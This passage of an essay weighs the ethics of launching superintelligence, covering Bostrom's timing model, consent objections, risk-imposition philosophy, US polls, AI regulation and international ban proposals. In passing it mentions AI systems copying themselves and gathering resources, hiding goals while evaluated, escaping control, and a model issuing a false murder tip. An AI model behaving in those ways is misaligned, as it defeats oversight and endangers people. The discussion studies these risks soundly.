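In a more realistic version, Bostrom separates the years before anyone can build artificial general intelligence from the time after it exists. In the early years, safety researchers have to guess what the system will be like. Once they have it, they can probe it, restrict it and use its help, so he expects a few weeks or months of very fast safety progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and diminishing returns after that. A pause is most useful at this late stage, and the best length is often a few months or a few years. It can even make sense to hurry through the early years to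 reach this stage, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He then adds safety tests, which brings his argument close to Arrow and Fisher's. At first the developers don't know whether the risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or something between, and each test fails with a probability equal to the true risk. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five, but repeated failures expose the worst systems. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results, because developers who keep to a preset launch date whatever the tests show lose the value of waiting.

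The best launch date also differs from person to person. Suppose a successful launch gave everyone 20 extra years. Somebody with 5 years left would gain on average at any risk of death below 80 per cent, while a child with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below 22 per cent. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off is a reason for speed. One objection is that someone who dies at 85 has had a full life and a child has not. Bostrom answers that old age seems complete partly because it now brings pain and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

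Even so, a pause may not be worthwhile in practice. Bostrom lists ways one could backfire. If it came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, where outsiders would see less of it. If chips kept improving during the pause, AI could leap forward when the pause ended. A pause could also become permanent.

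### Objections to the sums

The table favours short waits in large part because it assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. At that rate, 200 million people would die annually, more than three times the actual 62 million. The constant rate gives the right life expectancy but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years, when most people now alive are still young. With the actual rate, about 0.78 per cent, the best wait in the 20 per cent case rises from eight months to about eleven years. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than that, because the death rate rises as a population ages. Anyone who counts only living people would still have no reason to delay for centuries, but "a few years at most" is less secure than the table makes it look.

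Bostrom does not deny Häggström's case for the danger of superintelligence, but Häggström attacks Bostrom's moral assumptions. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's own earlier work did more than almost anyone's to draw attention to future generations. If everyone now living had a happy old age and no one came after them, Bostrom's calculation would show no loss.

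Even a little concern for humanity's survival can justify a much longer wait. Some people might give up one year in twenty of their own expected life to improve humanity's chances of survival. In the 20 per cent case, they could wait about seven years instead of eight months, which would cut the risk at launch from 19 per cent to about 9 per cent.

The paper considers only "existing people", as its title indicates. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Answering readers online, he added that he would not endorse counting only existing people, all things considered, but sees it as one perspective among several, which may deserve some weight in a fuller moral view. He also said governments give little weight to people not yet conceived, so in this respect the paper is closer to ordinary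 politics than longtermism is. His critics replied that governments plan for storing nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that someone can care less about future people than present ones and still care whether there are any.

Häggström finds the disclaimer too convenient. He thinks a scholar is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, and that politicians may take the calculations literally. This is a fair worry, because people will repeat the surgeon analogy and forget the assumptions. But it does not show that the calculations are wrong for someone who accepts those assumptions.

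Another objection is that Bostrom converts what people want into quality-adjusted years of life. Many people also want other things, such as a world they can understand, and some don't want to live for centuries. Häggström predicts that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Overriding them on the grounds that they misjudge their own interests would be paternalism. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier one for hers. This does not cover the wish for humanity to continue, which no similar wish for an earlier launch offsets.

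Averaging years of life also hides who gets them. Bostrom allows in a footnote that the risk can stand for the share of humanity that dies. On the simplest model, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, because the average of 56 years is more than the 40 expected without it, though hardly anyone would accept that bargain. Bostrom also assumes that everybody receives the longer life if the launch succeeds, and leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the machines.

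Häggström's sharpest complaint is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". A heart patient consents to an operation, but most of the eight billion people affected by an AI launch would not have been asked. Häggström thinks a launch should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom has said that the decision is unlikely to be made through ideally legitimate processes, so he is mainly interested in how people might nudge the outcome. That forecast may be realistic, but it does not give anyone the right to go ahead.

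Readers also complained that the paper gives little weight to medical progress without superintelligence. The surgery looks attractive partly because the patient has no other treatment. Bostrom does say that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. But he treats this as a special case, doesn't estimate how likely it is, and expects new treatments to spread slowly because they need long clinical trials. When readers pressed him, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. A government that wants more time for AI safety could therefore make delay less harmful by funding research on ageing, or by getting existing medicines to people who die for lack of them.

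### How far ahead to look

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that if humanity could settle the nearby galaxies, every second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion possible lives. He still concluded that caution matters more than haste, because galaxies last for billions of years. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million, so a delay of 10 million years would be worth it if it cut the chance of losing that future by one percentage point.

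If only people alive today count, reducing extinction risk justifies a far shorter delay. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is what ordinary mortality causes in about 15 months. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people would have to balance safety against speed. Other assumptions give answers in between. If every later century carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, as Thorstad supposed, humanity can expect about a thousand more years, and reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten years.

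Some people who favour speed want policy to rest only on near-term effects, because distant ones are so hard to predict. This is a good objection to a delay of 10 million years but a weaker one to caution, because the disaster that Hubinger fears would happen within a decade.

The 1,400-year life expectancy in Bostrom's model is also uncertain, because nobody can foresee death rates in the year 3000. If we count only the years of life people would have in the next 20 years, the model favours launching now over not launching when p(doom) is below about 21 per cent, provided that the new treatments reach everyone on the day of the launch. If the treatments took ten years to arrive, the limit would be about 5 per cent, and using the actual death rate as well would lower it to under 2 per cent. Almost nobody's p(doom) is high enough to rule out a launch when the limit is 97 per cent, but the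 median answer of the researchers surveyed in December 2024 rules one out when the limit is 5 per cent.

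## Who may accept a risk on behalf of everyone?

Calculations like Bostrom's show at most that launching a superintelligence would be a good bet for the average person. They don't settle whether anyone may make that bet for people who have not agreed to it. To explore this question, Häggström imagines a passenger riding in a taxi with his two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Nearly everyone would say no.

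Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 when Häggström wrote in August 2025.

| | The taxi | Releasing a powerful AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To arrive sooner | To give millions of people a useful product |
| If it goes wrong | Four people die | Perhaps everyone dies |
| Chance of disaster | 1 per cent | Nobody has a reliable estimate |
| If it goes well | Five minutes saved | Possibly very large benefits |
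| Whom the decision-maker asks | Everyone in the car | Few or none of eight billion people |
| If he holds back | Everyone arrives late | A rival may go ahead |

Häggström thinks the differences in odds, stakes and permission all give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. His case is clearest for permission. The unknown odds support Häggström less directly, because the true chance may be far below 1 per cent, though Altman cannot claim to know that it is. Both the danger and the benefit are larger in Altman's case, so the stakes call for more restraint only if the danger grows by more than the benefit. Häggström's three differences leave out the possibility of a rival, which favours Altman if the rival is real.

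Suppose two of the passengers like the idea and the third refuses. The driver should still wait, because in a car one person's refusal is enough. The same rule may seem right for AI.

### Is it wrong if nothing happens?

Suppose instead that the driver jumps the gap while his passengers are asleep and lands safely. On the counterfactual account he has not harmed them, since their lives go no worse than if he had waited. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* discusses a similar case, in which Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Rowe observes that Beth wrongs Adam on several plausible accounts, and treats whether the risk also harms him as a separate question.

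Some philosophers think that imposing a risk on Adam harms him, and that this is why Beth acts wrongly. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, calls this the Harm View and distinguishes two versions. In the first, the risk itself makes Adam worse off, because it frustrates his preference for safety (Claire Finkelstein's view) or sets back his interest in autonomy (John Oberdiek's). In the second, risk harms people through its consequences, such as lost sleep. Maheshwari rejects the first version and finds that the second explains the wrong in only a narrow range of cases.

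Adam, who sleeps soundly, falls outside that range. The second version would also give odd results for AI. If risking people's lives were wrong only because it frightened them, a laboratory that hid the danger would do less wrong than one whose staff spoke openly about it. It seems more accurate to say that Beth wronged Adam by gambling with a life that was not hers. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Oberdiek claims only that risking is prima facie wrong, meaning wrong unless something justifies it.

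### A veto for everyone

Consent is the obvious justification for imposing a risk, but it is hard to apply to a whole population. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a prima facie right not to have other people endanger one's health or property. He takes up the philosopher Robert Nozick's question of how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation. If every chance counts, nobody may drive through a town where other people live, but a limit below which chances don't count needs a justification. Nozick saw no place for such a limit in a tradition that treats even the theft of a penny as a violation. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* adds that a fixed limit would ignore how large the benefits are.

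The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed a personal limit, which Häggström discusses. A person's "Faust parameter" is the highest chance of extinction he would accept for the sake of advanced AI. Aaronson puts his own at 2 per cent, because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might remove them. Häggström warns against allowing 2 per cent for each new model, because the risks accumulate:

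0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

After 35 such releases, humanity would be more likely to be extinct than alive. Aaronson's limit also has no authority over his neighbours, who never agreed to it.

Doctors ask patients before exposing them to a risk, and a patient may refuse for any reason. Hansson argues that actual consent cannot work this way in a complex society. If everyone could veto any risk to themselves, one neighbour could stop another from driving, the other could stop the first from heating his house with coal, and the result would be "a society of stalemates". If only one person in a million worldwide refused a new AI model, there would be 8,000 vetoes. But Hansson also holds that a weaker rule should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", a phrase Häggström quotes.

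Universal vetoes fail by their own standard when every option is dangerous, because someone could veto each one. A healthy man could veto the launch of a superintelligence, and a woman dying of a disease it might cure could veto the delay. Hansson also objects to treating the public like patients. Patients giving informed consent accept or refuse a finished proposal, but a community may care more about taking part earlier, while there are still alternatives to choose from.

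### Fair shares of risk and benefit

Professional risk analysts usually don't require consent and accept a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total expected harm. Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in a factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion. Or he can vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. The analysts' approach favours sending the repairman, because the expected number of deaths is 0.9 rather than 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him.

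He then looks for a better rule, and corrects each version in the next:

1. *People may impose a risk if it brings a greater benefit to someone.* This allows them to sacrifice one person for the gain of others.
2. *The person at risk must herself gain more than she risks.* This would ban most driving, since strangers' journeys do nothing for her.
3. *People may also impose the same risk on one another if each gains from the arrangement.* This allows driving, but it does not let a town accept pollution from one factory in return for goods from another factory that pollutes somebody else's town.
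4. *The risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.* This allows a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society.
5. *The system must also be equitable.*

Advanced AI would currently have trouble meeting the fifth rule. Extinction would kill everyone, but a family in Mozambique without an internet connection can expect much less benefit from AI than an engineer in San Francisco who owns shares in an AI company. The risk is not mutual either, because the family is doing nothing that endangers San Francisco on that scale. A government could reduce the unfairness by sharing the profits and medicines that AI produces.

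But fair shares would not remove every objection. Whether the system works to a person's advantage depends on odds that nobody knows and on how much she wants what AI might bring. Someone who is content with her life could reject the bargain even if she received an equal share.

### Justifying a risk to each person

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a test for assessing such objections one at a time. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it by principles that other people could not reasonably reject. This gives everyone something like a veto, but an objection counts only if it is reasonable given other people's objections to the alternatives.

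Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whether to compare objections before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a vaccine would spare each of a million children a week of fever but kill one of them. Beforehand, a doctor can tell every parent that a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth accepting to avoid the fever, since families run similar risks on a long car journey. The programme then looks acceptable, although the doctor knows that a child will probably die. Afterwards, one child is dead, and the worst any other family would have faced without the vaccine is a week of fever. Comparing objections at this point makes the programme look wrong, but by the same reasoning, so is a lot of driving for pleasure.

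This disagreement matters more for robotaxis, which are almost certain to injure somebody, than for a superintelligence that would kill either everyone or no one. After a launch, either nobody would be left to hear a justification or nobody would have a death to complain about. So the people who launch it must justify the risk beforehand, to people with very different prospects. In Bostrom's timing model, a risk that is worth taking for a man with five years to live can be far too high for a child with 70 years. The child's objection to an early launch seems reasonable, but so does the man's objection to a delay he may not survive.

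### The Trinity test

A gamble can be wrong even if it pays off. Hansson gives the example of an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single very heavy load crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50 per cent chance of falling. She does nothing, and it holds. Almost anyone would say she chose wrongly, but judging by the actual result would make her choice right. Nobody could use that standard to make a decision either, because the result is known only afterwards.

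The first atomic test, Trinity, was a gamble of this kind. The Manhattan Project carried it out in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, although physicists had not settled whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In a 1946 report, they still called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström argues that the people in charge took the risk without knowing, as physicists do now, that ignition could not happen.

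The physicists still considered the question open after several bombs had exploded without igniting the atmosphere. In wartime, a government might have had good reason to rely on the calculations it had. That defence depends on what the physicists had worked out before the test, and the test's success adds almost nothing to it.

Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, later recalled that they would have stopped if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million, though his colleague Hans Bethe disputed the story. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. An elected president had approved the project in secret, so voters could not object. Fallout from the test drifted over ranches and villages whose residents had received no warning, and Congress did not make them eligible for compensation until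 2025.

Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The company wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but that the risks needed further research. It released the model anyway, and no such disaster followed. As with Trinity, whether the release was justified depends on how good the tests were at the time.

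### Driving without permission

People who find these demands excessive often point to cars. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one in 6,700 people worldwide. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why AI companies should need permission to impose a smaller risk.

Part of the case for allowing driving is that drivers expose one another to similar dangers and most people gain from being able to travel. Governments also license drivers, require insurance and can close a street. Road deaths are spread over time, so people can learn from them and change the rules. But driving is a weaker precedent than this suggests, because more than nine in ten road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries, and many of the victims are walking or cycling. The present system may also fail Hansson's fifth rule,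 in which case it cannot be used to justify other risks.

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) argue in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* that if precaution were a moral rule, ordinary public decisions about risk would be immoral. They discuss the view that playing Russian roulette with another person's head is wrong without that person's consent, even if the chance of death is one in many millions. They add that it would be wrong even with a toy gun that squirts water. Yet governments allow traffic for the sake of faster and cheaper transport, which they have no moral duty to provide.

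They conclude that the precautionary principle is a political norm that requires governments to reconcile the moral duty not to impose risks without consent with the community's other goals and needs. A country in famine may therefore put growing enough food ahead of making food safer, while a rich country may do the opposite. They want each community to settle its own version of the principle through public debate.

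This describes well how governments make decisions about roads, and it explains why those decisions can be legitimate even when some citizens object. It works less well for AI. A community can make this choice for itself when its own members bear most of the risk, but a superintelligence that escaped in California would also endanger people in other countries, and no political community yet includes everyone it could kill.

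### The cost of saying no

Another reply is that people who refuse a technology also impose risks on others. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar acknowledge that banning pesticides in poor countries may spread malaria, and that a desire for security can be a self-indulgence available only to wealthy societies. If AI could cure cancer, a healthy voter who blocked it would also be making a decision about other people's lives.

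This is a strong objection to a government that bans a safe and useful medical program, because the ban stops a patient from getting help that someone is willing to give her. It is weaker as a defence of launching a system that might kill everyone. A patient with an incurable disease may take an untested drug because the danger is mainly hers, but she may not take one that could kill everybody else on the ward, however much she needs it. The other patients owe her a serious search for a safer treatment, but they are not obliged to risk their lives for her.

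### Asking the public

If neither a private company nor each individual can have the final word, elected governments are the natural alternative. In *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, the technology ethicist Green (2023) observes that the buyer of a self-driving car signs forms that protect the manufacturer, but the pedestrian it might hit does not. Sending a consent form to every American would be impractical, so Green looks to representative government and a public conversation about which uses of AI people will accept. He does not explain how to tell when that conversation has produced an answer.

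Häggström asks for more. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it. He also thinks companies need voters' consent even if catastrophe never comes, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and of society.

Governments already make decisions for everyone, including decisions about nuclear weapons that could kill millions of foreigners. President Trump has publicly resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). An elected leader's refusal to intervene is some kind of democratic decision, but American voters are at most about 4 per cent of humanity, and their votes for a president depend on taxes, immigration and much else besides AI. Majority approval also would not justify putting most of the danger on a minority,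 so an election cannot replace a fair division of the risks.

Pollsters at least ask about AI separately. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published in October, reports a survey of 2,140 American adults on the speed of AI's development in the United States. Fortune reported that 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". The margin of error was plus or minus 2.9 points. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

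The majority does not seem to depend on which answers people could choose. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey from February, seven months earlier, that also recorded people who were not sure. Sixty-three per cent still said AI was advancing "too quickly", while 19 per cent thought the pace was about right and 16 per cent were not sure.

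These figures count against any claim that Americans have silently agreed to the present pace, but they do not show what people would agree to instead. Someone may answer "too fast" because she fears extinction, because a data centre is going up near her home, or because she drives a lorry and fears losing her job. The question leaves out the odds of harm and the downsides of slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) shows how much these omissions matter. In the mid-September poll it reports, very few people wanted to stop AI completely and most wanted to slow it down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

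A patient's consent to treatment must be informed, but a doctor has to respect even an ill-informed refusal. By that standard, a poll could be enough to refuse a technology but never enough to approve it. The rule suits medicine because a patient's refusal affects mainly the patient. When a country refuses a technology, people who wanted it also go without, so a ban needs informed support too. Campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" would have to explain how to measure it.

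Elected politicians are supposed to turn vague unease into a decision that somebody has to answer for. But in the same AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more.

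## When should caution begin, and what should it require?

Most versions of the precautionary principle call for intervention once a possible harm is likely and severe enough. In *Time for Caution*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) points out that harms serious enough to cross this threshold usually build up over many acts, none of which crosses it alone. One new house on a flood plain makes flooding hardly any worse, so a council that judges each application separately can approve a thousand houses that together make it much worse.

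### Each release passes

Vredenburgh applies this to AI. Each slightly more advanced system adds a little to the chance of extinction, but too little to trigger the principle. Judged alone, a release may even look like something a cautious government should favour, because it adds very little danger and brings large benefits, such as better medical care. Judged together with all the other releases, it looks like part of a gamble that a cautious government would refuse. The principle does not specify which way to judge it, and no choice is right both ways. Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the short-term view, as they have with climate change.

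Aaronson's Faust parameter is the chance of human extinction he would accept, once, in exchange for everything AI might bring, and he sets it at 2 per cent. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he notes that some readers took this figure for a forecast. He separately thinks there is a chance of about 2 per cent that the present AI race plays a central part in human extinction.

If companies set the limit at a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe per release, and each release reaches that limit, the total chance passes one half at the 35th release. Lower limits slow this build-up but do not stop it.

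| Number of releases | 2% risk each | 0.5% risk each | 0.058% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 35 | 51% | 16% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% | 6% |

The last column shows what it would take to keep Aaronson's 2 per cent as a total for 35 releases. Each could carry a risk of

1 − 0.98^(1/35) ≈ 0.058 per cent

or about one in 1,730.

### A budget for the whole series

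A total risk budget is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to put into practice. By the rule of three, companies would need about 5,200 harmless releases of comparable systems to show that the risk of each is below one in 1,730. The budget also has to cover the whole world, because if three companies each allow themselves a 2 per cent risk, humanity faces a risk of nearly 6 per cent.

Even if someone could measure the risks, people would be tempted to reopen the budget. Thoma thinks they will often break a precautionary rule because they ignore bygone risks, meaning dangers that have already passed without harm. Suppose the budget is spent after 35 releases and nothing has gone wrong. The next model carries a risk of one in 1,730, the same as the first, which the government approved without hesitation. Refusing it now seems arbitrary, since the earlier risks can no longer hurt anyone. But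 if the government resets the count after every success, the budget no longer limits the total risk.

A limit on the risk taken in each future year avoids counting past risk. But it controls only how fast risk accumulates, so a ceiling of 0.1 per cent a year still allows a total risk of nearly 10 per cent over a century.

Thoma concludes that a precautionary principle has to govern conduct over time, not single choices. She adds that such a rule invites delay, because the threshold is vague and one more step never seems to matter. Governments deal with a similar problem in driving by setting a speed limit. A limit of 30 miles an hour is somewhat arbitrary, but the police can check whether drivers obey it. A rule for AI could use a date or an amount of computing power in the same way, and people would have to accept that this line is somewhat arbitrary too.

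Another possibility is to wait for an accident bad enough to change people's minds. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to produce a ban. Vredenburgh, discussing their paper, objects that a regulator who deliberately enforces safety rules loosely, hoping for a useful disaster, treats the victims as a mere means of protecting others. A regulator who does not want an accident can only hope that, if one happens, it is large enough to alarm people and small enough to survive.

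### Who must prove what

Governments and campaigners have proposed measures of very different strength, and the main difference between them is what a developer has to prove.

| Measure | Live example | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Developers report what they know, and others must show that a system is dangerous |
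| Outside audits | Illinois's SB 315, the White House accord | Developers must show that their safety procedures work |
| Proof before release | The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses | Developers must show that a product meets set standards |
| Conditional pause | The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence | Developers must convince scientists and the public |
| Ban | A proposed international agreement | States must show that nobody is doing the forbidden work |

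SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York has already opened registration. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

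Under both laws a developer may release whatever it likes, provided it makes the required disclosures to the authorities. If the deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the company discovers it, as such deadlines usually do, it does not cover the 72 days before Anthropic noticed its model's false murder tip. But disclosure helps with Thoma's problem, because adding up the risks of a series requires a record of each part.

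These state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls a costly regime of varying state laws. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, describes a White House plan to override them. The plan was still a proposal in July.

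Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers as internal controls, a company team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI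 standards*. According to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*, the accord has no legal force and sets no penalties, but leaves room for later legislation.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for commitments under an AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed it agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will aim to review compliance by the same January date.

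An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures even if those procedures are poor. Under the accord, the companies write the standards and choose who checks them, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic has promised to go further and give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), these evaluators will be able to report on incidents and assess models during training. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

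### Proof before release

Drug regulation is the usual model for requiring proof in advance. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how American regulators put the burden of proof on a drug's developer and keep monitoring the drug after approval. It identifies the same approach in the EU AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by expected risk. High-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, must pass tests before they reach the market.

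The Act has been law since August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission has also withdrawn a planned liability directive that AEI treated as the Act's companion. For most high-risk uses the provider assesses its own product, so it faces a lighter burden of proof than a drug company does.

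The US government can examine some AI models before release, but developers do not have to pass a test. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. An executive order in June made it possible for the government to have up to 30 days of access before a model's release, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework for this access in August but declined to publish it.

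Requiring proof of safety in advance works where people agree on what a test would show. A regulator can feed a hiring program thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the rejection rates. No such test exists for loss of control, since a machine that hides its goals would behave well while people were watching. A law that demanded proof against that danger would amount to a ban until somebody invented the test. Supporters of a ban may welcome that, but they should defend it as a ban, because legislators who think they are voting for tests like those for new drugs will expect some models to pass.

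### A pause with conditions, and a ban

The Statement on Superintelligence, a nonbinding petition from October 2025, calls for the development of superintelligence to wait for scientific consensus and public support. It doesn't explain who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus or whether a system under construction was a superintelligence.

The case for caution depends heavily on where the burden of proof falls. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an October 2026 Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, notes that experts have not agreed that extinction is likely, and treats this as a reason for "prudence more than panic". The Statement's signatories start from nearly the same fact, that experts have not agreed that superintelligence would be safe, and conclude that nobody should build it. More surveys of experts will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what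 to do when experts are divided.

The law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precautionary principle's exact legal content. Even if this duty exists, it would not determine whether a state must require incident reports or halt development.

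The most detailed plan for halting it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit to train, so companies could not train another model on that scale, though they could keep using today's models. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 of a leading type, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. The agreement would also ban some research on better training methods.

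This answers Thoma's worry about vagueness, because an inspector can count operations and chips. But the limit would have to fall over time, since better methods get more ability out of the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and open some paths to authoritarian power. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist. They accept these drawbacks because they regard even a 10 per cent chance of extinction as intolerable, so someone who puts the chance at one in a million would have little reason to sign.

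### If one stops, will another go ahead?

A common objection to the stronger measures is that anyone who holds back lets someone less careful take the lead. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the June order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Some of Coxon's colleagues stayed in their jobs because they had the same worry about rival companies.

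The objection assumes that a rival is close behind, will press on regardless, and will build a system that is no safer. These assumptions are sometimes false. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to outside evaluators on 12 September, Altman promised within hours to match him, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). But evaluators cost a company much less than a year's delay, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a pause. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

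Two papers from 2026 use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to examine whether states could agree. Their figures are calculated from assumed inputs, not measured.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when a moratorium would serve a state's own interest. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on expert surveys. Two of the seven researchers have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence.

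A simplified version of the argument has two equally strong states. Winning the race safely is worth 1 to a state, and losing it safely is worth 0. If only one state races, it wins. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning. A catastrophe hurts both equally. The table gives each state's average result when a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and when it is ten times as bad.

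| This state | The other state | Catastrophe costs 1 | Catastrophe costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| Pauses | Races | −0.15 | −1.50 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −1.08 |

If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer a mutual pause. If the harm is set at 10, each state does best by doing what the other does. A mutual pause can then last if each side believes the other will keep to it.

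In this version, the switch from racing to pausing comes when a catastrophe is about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If racing carried a 1 per cent risk instead of 15, the figure would be 49. Someone who thinks human extinction is thousands of times worse than losing a race will favour a pause at either level of risk, but a leader who thinks the risk is tiny, or mainly fears losing to an enemy, will not.

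In the full model of Roussel and colleagues, one state can be ahead. In some cases the leading state then pauses for fear of catastrophe while the weaker state races, hoping to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues argue that open letters and opinion polls show that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. Polls are only indirect evidence for this, since the players in the model are governments.

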